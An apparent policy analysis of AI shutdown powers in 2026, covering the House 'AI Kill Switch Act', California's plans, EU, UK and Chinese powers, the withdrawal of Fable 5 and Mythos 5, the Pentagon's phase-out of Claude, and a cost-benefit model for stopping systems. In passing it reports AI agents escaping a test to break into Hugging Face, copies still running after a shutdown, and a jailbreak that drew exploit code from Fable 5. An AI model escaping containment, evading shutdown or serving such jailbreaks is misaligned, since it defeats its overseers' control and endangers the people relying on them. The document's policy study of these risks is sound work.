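On 23 July 2026 Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would give the secretary of homeland security the power to order a shutdown, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The table summarises the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026).

| Part of the bill | What it provides |
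|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI systems whose development took more than $100 million of computing power at US cloud prices |
| Companies covered | Those that run such a system, offer it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year |
| Required capability | Companies must be able to stop the model from producing output, end users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down |
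| Reporting | Companies must report an incident within 15 days of learning about it |
| Who decides | The secretary, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence |
| After an order | The company keeps the weights and records, notifies users and confirms that it has complied, and the department checks |
| Review | The company may ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, and may go to a federal appeals court within 60 days |
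| Penalties | Up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions |

The secretary would have 90 days after the bill became law to write the detailed rules. These could require gradual measures, such as throttling a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving essential work to an older version. The secretary would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill exempts systems that an organisation offers only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

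The bill's $100 million computing threshold may be too high to cover models such as Kimi K3. If training Kimi K3 took 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations, it would have used about 5.3 million chip-hours, at 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip. At an assumed $3 an hour, that would have cost about $16 million. Even if experiments and failed attempts tripled the total, it would be under half the threshold. As computing gets cheaper, $100 million will buy more computing, so the bill would exempt increasingly powerful models unless the secretary used the yearly power to revise the definitions.

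The bill would be little help in the Brown University scenario. It would not cover a mid-sized firm that runs an agent for itself, because the firm neither offers the agent to others nor earns $500 million from it. The bill probably would cover the original developer, but the developer has no control over the firm's copy. The secretary could order a company to act, but would gain no power over the data centre, the network or the utility. Colgan and colleagues similarly criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision.

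**Trigger.** The secretary may issue an order after determining that one of four things has happened outside structured testing:

- Someone or something interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system did something unintended that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in damage.
- The system hid an ability, intention or action from a monitor or an off switch.
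- The system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The last of these is very broad. An agent that deletes a user's emails against instructions could arguably meet it, although the secretary's response would have to be proportionate. But the trigger is also narrow, because the incident must already have occurred. The bill mentions a "credible risk" of an incident only in describing the gradual measures that companies might have to be able to take. If the secretary had good evidence that a model was about to cause a disaster, but the model had not yet done anything wrong, the secretary would have no clear power to stop it.

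The bill may not cover the Hugging Face attack, although Lieu's office says it addresses it. The attack began in a test, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and that one of the models was unreleased. The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in, so its drafters presumably did not have that attack in mind. Government lawyers could argue that the test ended when the agents escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming, a form of adversarial testing, as taking place in a "controlled environment". A short amendment would be safer than relying on that argument.

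The reporting deadline is also too long for an emergency. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July, so under the bill it could have waited until 4 August to tell the government, 24 days after the agents first took data from Hugging Face.

A company must obey an order while it asks the secretary to reconsider. The secretary has five days to answer, and a failure to answer counts as a refusal. A mistaken order could last a week before the company received any answer, unless a court suspended it sooner. This is reasonable in a real emergency, since a rogue system could do a lot of damage during an appeal, but it also lets a wrong or malicious order do more harm.

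The largest fine, $20 million a day, would reach $500 million in 25 days. For a company earning $40 billion a year from its models, that is about 18% of daily revenue, so the company might pay the fine rather than comply if it thought the order was wrong. The secretary can also ask the attorney general to sue, and a company is less likely to defy a judge.

By late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. House Democrats had just elected Lieu chair of their caucus, and he wanted Congress to pass the bill before its term ended in January 2027. If Congress does not, supporters will have to reintroduce it. In *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu argues that the bill is urgent because advanced closed-weight models are already hacking into companies without permission. These are also the models that a developer's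 switch is most likely to stop.

### California's second attempt

In 2024, the California Legislature passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047), which would have required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training a large model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. The Legislature then passed a milder law, SB 53, which requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and allows the attorney general to seek fines.

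On 18 September 2026, Newsom issued an executive order that revived parts of the idea he had vetoed, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). *California AI Kill Switch Order Sets Nov 16 Deadline* (Mills, 2026) reports that the order gave state agencies until 16 November to recommend how to create a power to shut down AI models, but did not itself give anyone that power. *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) says Newsom appointed four experts to advise the agencies, including Gillian Hadfield, a specialist in AI governance, and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official.

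The recommendations came out on 18 November. They would require companies to prepare independently verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state could also limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that the shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system itself. It also reports that companies would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

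California's plan is better than the House bill because the state would learn of an incident sooner and developers would have to demonstrate that their switches work. But the plan still needs a legal definition of "emergency". Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority" into law.

### Washington or the states

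Lawyers disagree about whether a US state should have the power to order a shutdown. Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid*, argue that Congress must take charge because AI is central to national security and foreign relations. Rubenstein (2026), in *The Myth of Inevitability*, argues that states have a political opportunity, and perhaps a moral duty, to protect people unless Congress acts.

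If California ordered a company to shut down a model that the Pentagon was using in a war, the company could face a state penalty for leaving the model on and a federal demand not to turn it off. Congress could pass a law establishing whose order prevails. But if it blocked state action without creating a federal power, nobody would have the authority to order a shutdown.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill on overseeing advanced AI, would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. According to a summary that one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, published in November, states could keep stronger protections, but no revised text had appeared by the end of the month. Lieu also wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed.

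### Europe, Britain and China

The European Union's AI Act provides two kinds of power to stop an AI system. One belongs to whoever is supervising the system, not to a government. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, to give a human overseer a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The system should stop in a safe state, which makes this requirement closer to a refinery's emergency system than most American proposals are. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them.

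For general-purpose models, Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the European market. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect in August 2026. The Commission will normally gather evidence and talk to the developer before using them, so they are better suited to withdrawing a model that has proved too dangerous to sell than to stopping an agent that is already attacking hospitals. Withdrawing a model from the European market also doesn't stop it from running elsewhere.

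*You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports that the British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026. The argument was that a British switch would not protect anyone from superintelligent systems created in the United States. That is a good reason to seek an international agreement, as Burnham did two months later, but a weak reason to have no national shutdown power, because a switch could stop a rogue system running in a British data centre. In an extreme case, ministers could already make temporary regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, a general emergency law, though nobody has tried to use it against an AI system.

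China's government has broader powers than the United States government and more experience of using them. Its 2023 rules on generative AI let regulators suspend a service that breaks the law if the provider refuses to correct the problem or the case is serious. Its cybersecurity law allows authorities, with the State Council's approval, to temporarily restrict communications in a particular region to deal with major security incidents. In 2009, after riots in Xinjiang, the authorities cut most of the region off from the internet for about ten months. China could therefore probably disconnect a rogue AI system faster than the United States could. The danger is that a government may also use its power over networks for other purposes, as China did in Xinjiang.

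### The case against giving anyone the switch

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use the proposed kill switches, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. The House bill names a decision-maker, so the criticism applies to it mainly on the other two points. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* also objects that proposals in California and Congress assume somebody can recognise an approaching catastrophe. OpenAI's staff could see the agents' message board in June but did not recognise what it meant, and an official in Washington with a 15-day-old report is unlikely to do better.

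Precise triggers would help, but they could delay a shutdown. If the law required ten deaths, officials could not act until ten people had died. A vaguer standard would let them act earlier, but also for bad reasons. Congress could give the secretary a broad power that expires after, say, three days unless a judge agrees to extend it. Officials could then respond quickly to unclear evidence, and a politically motivated order would not last long.

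Abuse of this power is a realistic concern. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* notes that the Trump administration would decide when to use it. The secretary must consult two other officials, but they also serve the president. Agents from all the leading developers have pursued unintended goals, so an administration might shut down the models of a company it disliked and overlook the same behaviour at a company it favoured. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic earlier in 2026 makes this easy to imagine. The bill requires a report to Congress after every order and allows a court appeal, which would expose a flimsy justification but might not prevent damage in the first few days.

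Nvidia objects to chip locks because attackers would try to use them. That objection is weaker against the House bill, under which the secretary sends an order and the company's staff carry it out, so the government has no switch for attackers to take over. The staff could check that the order was genuine by telephone or with a digital signature. Most large developers can already cut off their users, so a thief with the right passwords could do so with or without the bill. An attacker might also provoke an incident so that the government orders a shutdown.

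American law also has limited reach abroad. An order to an American developer applies to users everywhere if the developer runs the model itself, as is the case for most of the strongest models. It would not stop a Chinese company's service or an open-weight model on a private server in another country. The power would therefore be most useful for systems whose owners are easiest to find and most likely to cooperate without an order, though it would still matter if such an owner hesitated.

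### What supporters say, and what the public wants

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, has the strongest reply to the critics. He points out that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut one down, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A duty to build and maintain a switch is worth having even if Congress never agrees on when the government may use it. One reason is that OpenAI found another version running days after it thought it had stopped them all.

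Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, another advocacy group, says that "brakes are the reason cars go fast." He expects companies with reliable shutdown controls to release products faster and win customers that their competitors cannot. That is plausible for customers such as hospitals and banks, which have to answer for failures, but Beall offers no evidence that customers have chosen products on this basis. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligent AI, supports the bill but says it is not enough to deal with the risk of human extinction.

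Polls suggest wide support for a shutdown switch and more divided opinion about pausing development. In a September 2026 poll that Klaassen and Frazier cite, six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will "someday destroy humanity", and half said development should be paused. Lieu's office cites a survey by the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulating AI. In that survey, 86% of voters supported requiring developers to have a guaranteed way to shut down their systems. The surveys had different samples and questions, but if both figures held for the same people, at least 36% would want a switch without wanting a pause.

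The 86% figure is probably high partly because the requirement seems to have no drawbacks. People might answer differently if the question named the official who would control the switch, or the services that would stop working when someone used it.

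## What switching off costs, and whether a government will pay it

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two of the world's most capable AI models three days after their release. This was apparently the first time the government had forced a commercial AI product offline (Stan, 2026, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). The shutdown was fairly easy because hardly anyone depended on the models yet and the company cooperated.

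### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public, and classifiers blocked requests that might help a hacker. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations that were using it to defend software against attack.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order. IT Pro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reports that it came from the Commerce Department. Export controls normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), this order covered access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's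 own foreign employees. American users could lawfully have kept their access, but the order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled Fable and Mythos for everyone the same day. Its other models stayed available.

The government's letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that officials had learned that Amazon researchers had reported a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The researchers used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software weaknesses and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

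Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed the reasons for it. It said no developer can currently make a model that resists every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to the whole industry would halt nearly all new releases. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set by law. In its later tests, less capable models, including Kimi K2.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, also found the weaknesses. Every model it tested could write the same code.

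Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. If the results are right, the order did little to reduce the danger described in Amazon's report, because foreigners could get the same help from Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. The government may have been more worried about the abilities a better jailbreak would unlock. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software.

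### How the models came back

On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Schenck (2026) notes in *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale* that Mythos 5 remained available only to trusted partners.

The main technical change was a new classifier that blocks the reported jailbreak in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, an older model answers instead and the user gets a notice. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic reports that government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong, so the technical improvement may have been modest.

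The government may have gained more from the promises that came with it. Anthropic offered officials earlier access to its most advanced models before release, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale that would rate jailbreaks by how much ability they add, how many tasks they work for, how easily an attacker could use them and how easily people could discover them. In June, governments had no agreed standard of this kind for deciding when to act.

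Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. They lost it for almost three weeks, but could go back to the models they had been using a few days earlier. The defenders who used Mythos 5 to protect software probably lost more. They went without it for at least two weeks because of an order meant to keep hackers from misusing it.

The case shows that a cooperative company can withdraw a model within hours. Anthropic controlled access to both models, neither model resisted, and no hospital or power grid had come to depend on them over years of use. Anthropic also kept the weights, so the withdrawal was easy to reverse. The case is much weaker evidence that anyone could stop a system that has copied itself elsewhere or that essential services rely on.

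It is also unclear how much disruption the government meant to accept, since its order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans. But it left the order in place for 18 days after it was obvious that Americans had lost access too. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. With such checks, a similar order would disrupt far fewer people, though companies would have to collect more personal information.

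### The order to stop using Claude

Earlier in 2026, the government had tried to stop using an AI system it already depended on. On 27 February, after the Pentagon's contract dispute with Anthropic, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products immediately, but gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase them out.

Some agencies acted within days, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude at once, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. The health department announced that it was disabling Claude, and on 2 March told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which it would have been better to do before the order came.

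The military took much longer. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and by March 2026 American forces were using it in the war with Iran. On 5 March the Pentagon gave its departments 180 days, until about 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. Twelve days later the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start the transition, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

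*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models by 10 September. The Pentagon missed its deadline because Claude was part of several systems, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026). On 5 October, 220 days after the president's order, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. Prensa Libre republished the story as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

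The Pentagon could presumably have stopped using Claude sooner if it had thought Claude was about to cause a disaster. It was changing suppliers and wanted its work to continue, so 220 days is an estimate of how long it takes to replace a model, not how long it takes to stop using one. But officials can stop sooner only if they are willing to do without the model until a replacement is ready.

The government also pressed Anthropic to keep supplying Claude. Before the ban, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had warned that he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to compel the company to provide Claude without restrictions. Trump then threatened criminal consequences if Anthropic did not help during the phase-out. In court, the company argued that the government was contradicting itself by calling it a security risk while requiring it to continue its services,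 according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In wartime, a developer that came to think its own model was unsafe might face similar pressure to leave it running.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model once it is on military systems. A Pentagon memo had warned that the company might disable Claude in the middle of an operation, but the government later backed away from this claim. Anthropic's lack of access protects the military from a supplier that changes its mind during a war, but it also means that only the military and its other contractors could stop the model if it went wrong.

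### Two courts and two laws

The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws, so the company challenged the labels in two courts (A&O Shearman, *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*). In California, District Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the first label and the president's order on 26 March. Her injunction did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude (Lin, 2026). On 27 August she ruled permanently in Anthropic's favour, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. MeriTalk notes that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier by lawful means.

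On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to suspend the second label, because it did not want judges to manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict". On 25 September it found "ample support" for the label, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still going in November.

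These rulings concern who may sell AI to the government, so they are only indirect evidence about shutdowns. But if the appeals court will not interfere with the military's choice of AI during a war, it would probably also be reluctant to order the military to switch off an AI system.

### When stopping is worth the cost

Suppose officials think an AI system will cause a disaster with probability p, and that the disaster would do harm H. Stopping the system causes a loss C, whether or not it would have caused a disaster, and prevents the disaster with probability q.

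If they leave the system running, the expected loss is pH. If they stop it, they pay C and still face the disaster when the stop fails, so the expected loss is C + (1 − q)pH. Stopping is better when

C + (1 − q)pH < pH,

which simplifies to p > C / (qH).

Suppose stopping the system costs $200 million, the disaster would cost $10 billion, and a stop works half the time. The threshold for stopping is then a 4% chance of disaster, which is $200 million divided by half of $10 billion. At a 3% chance, the expected loss is $300 million if officials leave the system on and $350 million if they stop it, so they should leave it on. At 6%, the figures are $600 million and $500 million, so they should stop it.

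Officials should therefore sometimes switch off a system that is probably safe. At a threshold of 4%, up to 24 out of 25 shutdowns could turn out to have been unnecessary, even if the government followed the rule perfectly. It would be unfair to judge the official who ordered a shutdown only by whether a disaster was coming.

For a much larger disaster, with H at $10 trillion, the threshold would be only 0.004%, or one in 25,000. Nobody can reliably distinguish a one in 25,000 chance of an AI catastrophe from a one in 250,000 chance, so the formula gives little practical guidance for disasters of that size. People who agree about the cost of a shutdown can therefore disagree completely about whether to order one.

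Waiting for better evidence can also make a system harder to stop, because it may spread in the meantime. Suppose officials estimate the danger at 3% on Monday, just below the threshold of 4%, and decide to wait. By Tuesday new evidence has raised their estimate to 15%, but the system has copied itself and a stop now has only a 10% chance of working. That lower chance raises the threshold to 20%, so stopping still isn't worthwhile. The officials followed the rule on both days, but on Monday they should have considered that q, the chance that a stop works, could fall while they waited.

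### How dependence raises the cost

The cost of stopping depends on how much work the system does, how much of that work can continue without it, and how long a replacement takes. Suppose a government's AI system does work worth $20 million a day. If people and other software can do half of it, and a replacement takes 20 days, stopping costs $20 million × 0.5 × 20 days, or $200 million. The table keeps H at $10 billion and q at 0.5.

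| Situation | Work that continues | Days to replace | Cost of stopping | Threshold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Trained staff and a substitute are ready | 50% | 20 | $200 million | 4% |
| The government has cut the staff | 10% | 20 | $360 million | 7.2% |
| Replacement takes as long as the Pentagon's | 50% | 220 | $2.2 billion | 44% |
| Both | 10% | 220 | $3.96 billion | 79% |

In the last case, the government should leave the system on even if a disaster is more likely than not. If stopping the system cost more than $5 billion, even a certain disaster would not justify it.

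A system that does more work can usually also do more damage, so H may rise along with C. If both double, the threshold stays the same. Dependence raises the threshold when a government loses the skills and staff it would need to work without the system faster than the system's power to do harm grows. That can happen gradually through routine administration, without anyone planning it.

One US defence official told Vincent that staff must run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. The rule was meant to make them learn to use AI, but it could also leave fewer people used to working without it. A second official said that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. This is one person's impression, but someone who works 12 times as fast with a tool will be reluctant to give it up.

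The government itself found it hard to do without Anthropic. In February, Trump wrote that the government would not do business with the company again. By April, White House officials were discussing collaboration on Mythos, an earlier Anthropic model with advanced hacking skills, and NASA and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to use it. Lin's injunction had blocked the president's order by then, but officials were seeking out a product that the administration had called a security risk less than two months before.

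### Outages and plans for working without AI

Outages are a rough test of dependence because they stop a service without warning. On 10 June 2025 a fault disrupted ChatGPT for much of the day, which inconvenienced many people but caused no known disaster. This is mildly reassuring about chatbots, but users knew the service would soon return, and organisations have since given AI agents far more work.

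The best-known recent outage, which did not involve AI, began on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. The insurance firm Parametrix put the direct loss to the largest American companies at about $5.4 billion. If stopping a widely used AI system cost that much, the threshold in the example would be 108%, so stopping would never be worthwhile. A more reliable switch matters most when shutdowns are expensive, and in this case one that worked 90% of the time would lower the threshold to 60%.

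In *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, McEachran (2026) warns that a shutdown could disrupt everyday work around the world and that organisations must plan for one. A useful plan would at least list every process that depends on the model and name a substitute for each. In March, the health department told its staff to do this, but only after the order to stop had arrived.

The Pentagon's remedy is to use several models. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that it had been a mistake to be "solely reliant on one model", whatever happened with Anthropic. Having several suppliers makes it much easier to stop using one model. It would help less if officials had to stop using all of them, for example because they shared a dangerous flaw. It could even make the military more dependent on AI in general, because officials have less reason to keep people trained for the work when they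 can reliably replace one model with another.

### Who takes the blame, and who gets ahead

Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist, has argued that incentives work against using an off switch. An official who shuts a system down causes an immediate, visible loss, but nobody sees a disaster that the shutdown prevents. Suppose the official expects full blame for the loss from a shutdown but only a quarter of the blame for a disaster, because the developer and other officials would share it. The official's threshold for a shutdown is then 16% instead of 4%.

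In 1976 the US government feared a deadly influenza epidemic and vaccinated more than 40 million people. The epidemic never came, some people developed a rare nerve disorder after vaccination, and the head of the Centers for Disease Control lost his job. The vaccination was defensible on the early evidence, but other officials could easily have learned that a false alarm could end their careers. A law could reduce this problem by setting the triggers for an AI shutdown in advance, so that the official who follows them is not solely to blame.

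A company has a similar problem, because it loses revenue and customers when it withdraws a model, while much of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people. Legal liability for that harm would bring the company's threshold for withdrawing a model closer to society's.

Rivalry between countries raises the threshold in two ways. A government that stops its best system may fall behind, which adds to C. If a rival keeps running an equally dangerous system, a government that stops its own may do little to prevent the disaster, which lowers q. If rivalry doubled C to $400 million and halved q to 0.25, the threshold in the main example would rise from 4% to 16%.

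This argument is much stronger against a long pause than against a short stop. Suppose a country's AI systems are four months ahead of its rival's. Withdrawing a model for 19 days, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, would shorten that lead by at most about a sixth, and probably much less, because research can continue while customers have no access. In a war, a few days can matter much more, as the appeals court's reluctance to interfere suggests.

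The June order is also evidence that rivalry doesn't always keep AI systems running. The US government restricted its own industry's strongest public model while competing with China over technology. However, the order targeted foreigners, so fear of rivals may have been one reason for it.

### Emergencies in which governments have paid

Governments sometimes accept severe disruption and economic loss to stop something dangerous. After hijackers flew airliners into buildings on 11 September 2001, American officials ordered every civilian aircraft to land. About 4,500 were in the air, and controllers cleared the sky within a few hours. In spring 2020 many governments closed schools and businesses to slow the spread of Covid-19, and Britain's economy shrank by about a fifth in three months.

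People were already dying in both cases, so officials did not have to persuade anyone that the danger was real. The same would probably be true of an AI system that had visibly caused a disaster and might cause another. The two cases are less reassuring about a system that has done nothing obvious yet, or whose logs look normal. The June order is encouraging here because the government acted on a report, before anyone had shown that the jailbreak had caused harm. But the models were new, and other models could do most of the same work.

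Japan's response to the Fukushima accident in 2011 is a closer parallel to giving up an AI system that a country relies on. Nuclear power had supplied almost 30% of the country's electricity. After the meltdowns, the other reactors went offline one by one for inspections and did not restart. By May 2012 none was running. Japan paid heavily for imported fuel and asked people to use less electricity, but it avoided a general blackout because it still had gas, coal and oil plants, and enough people who knew how to run them.
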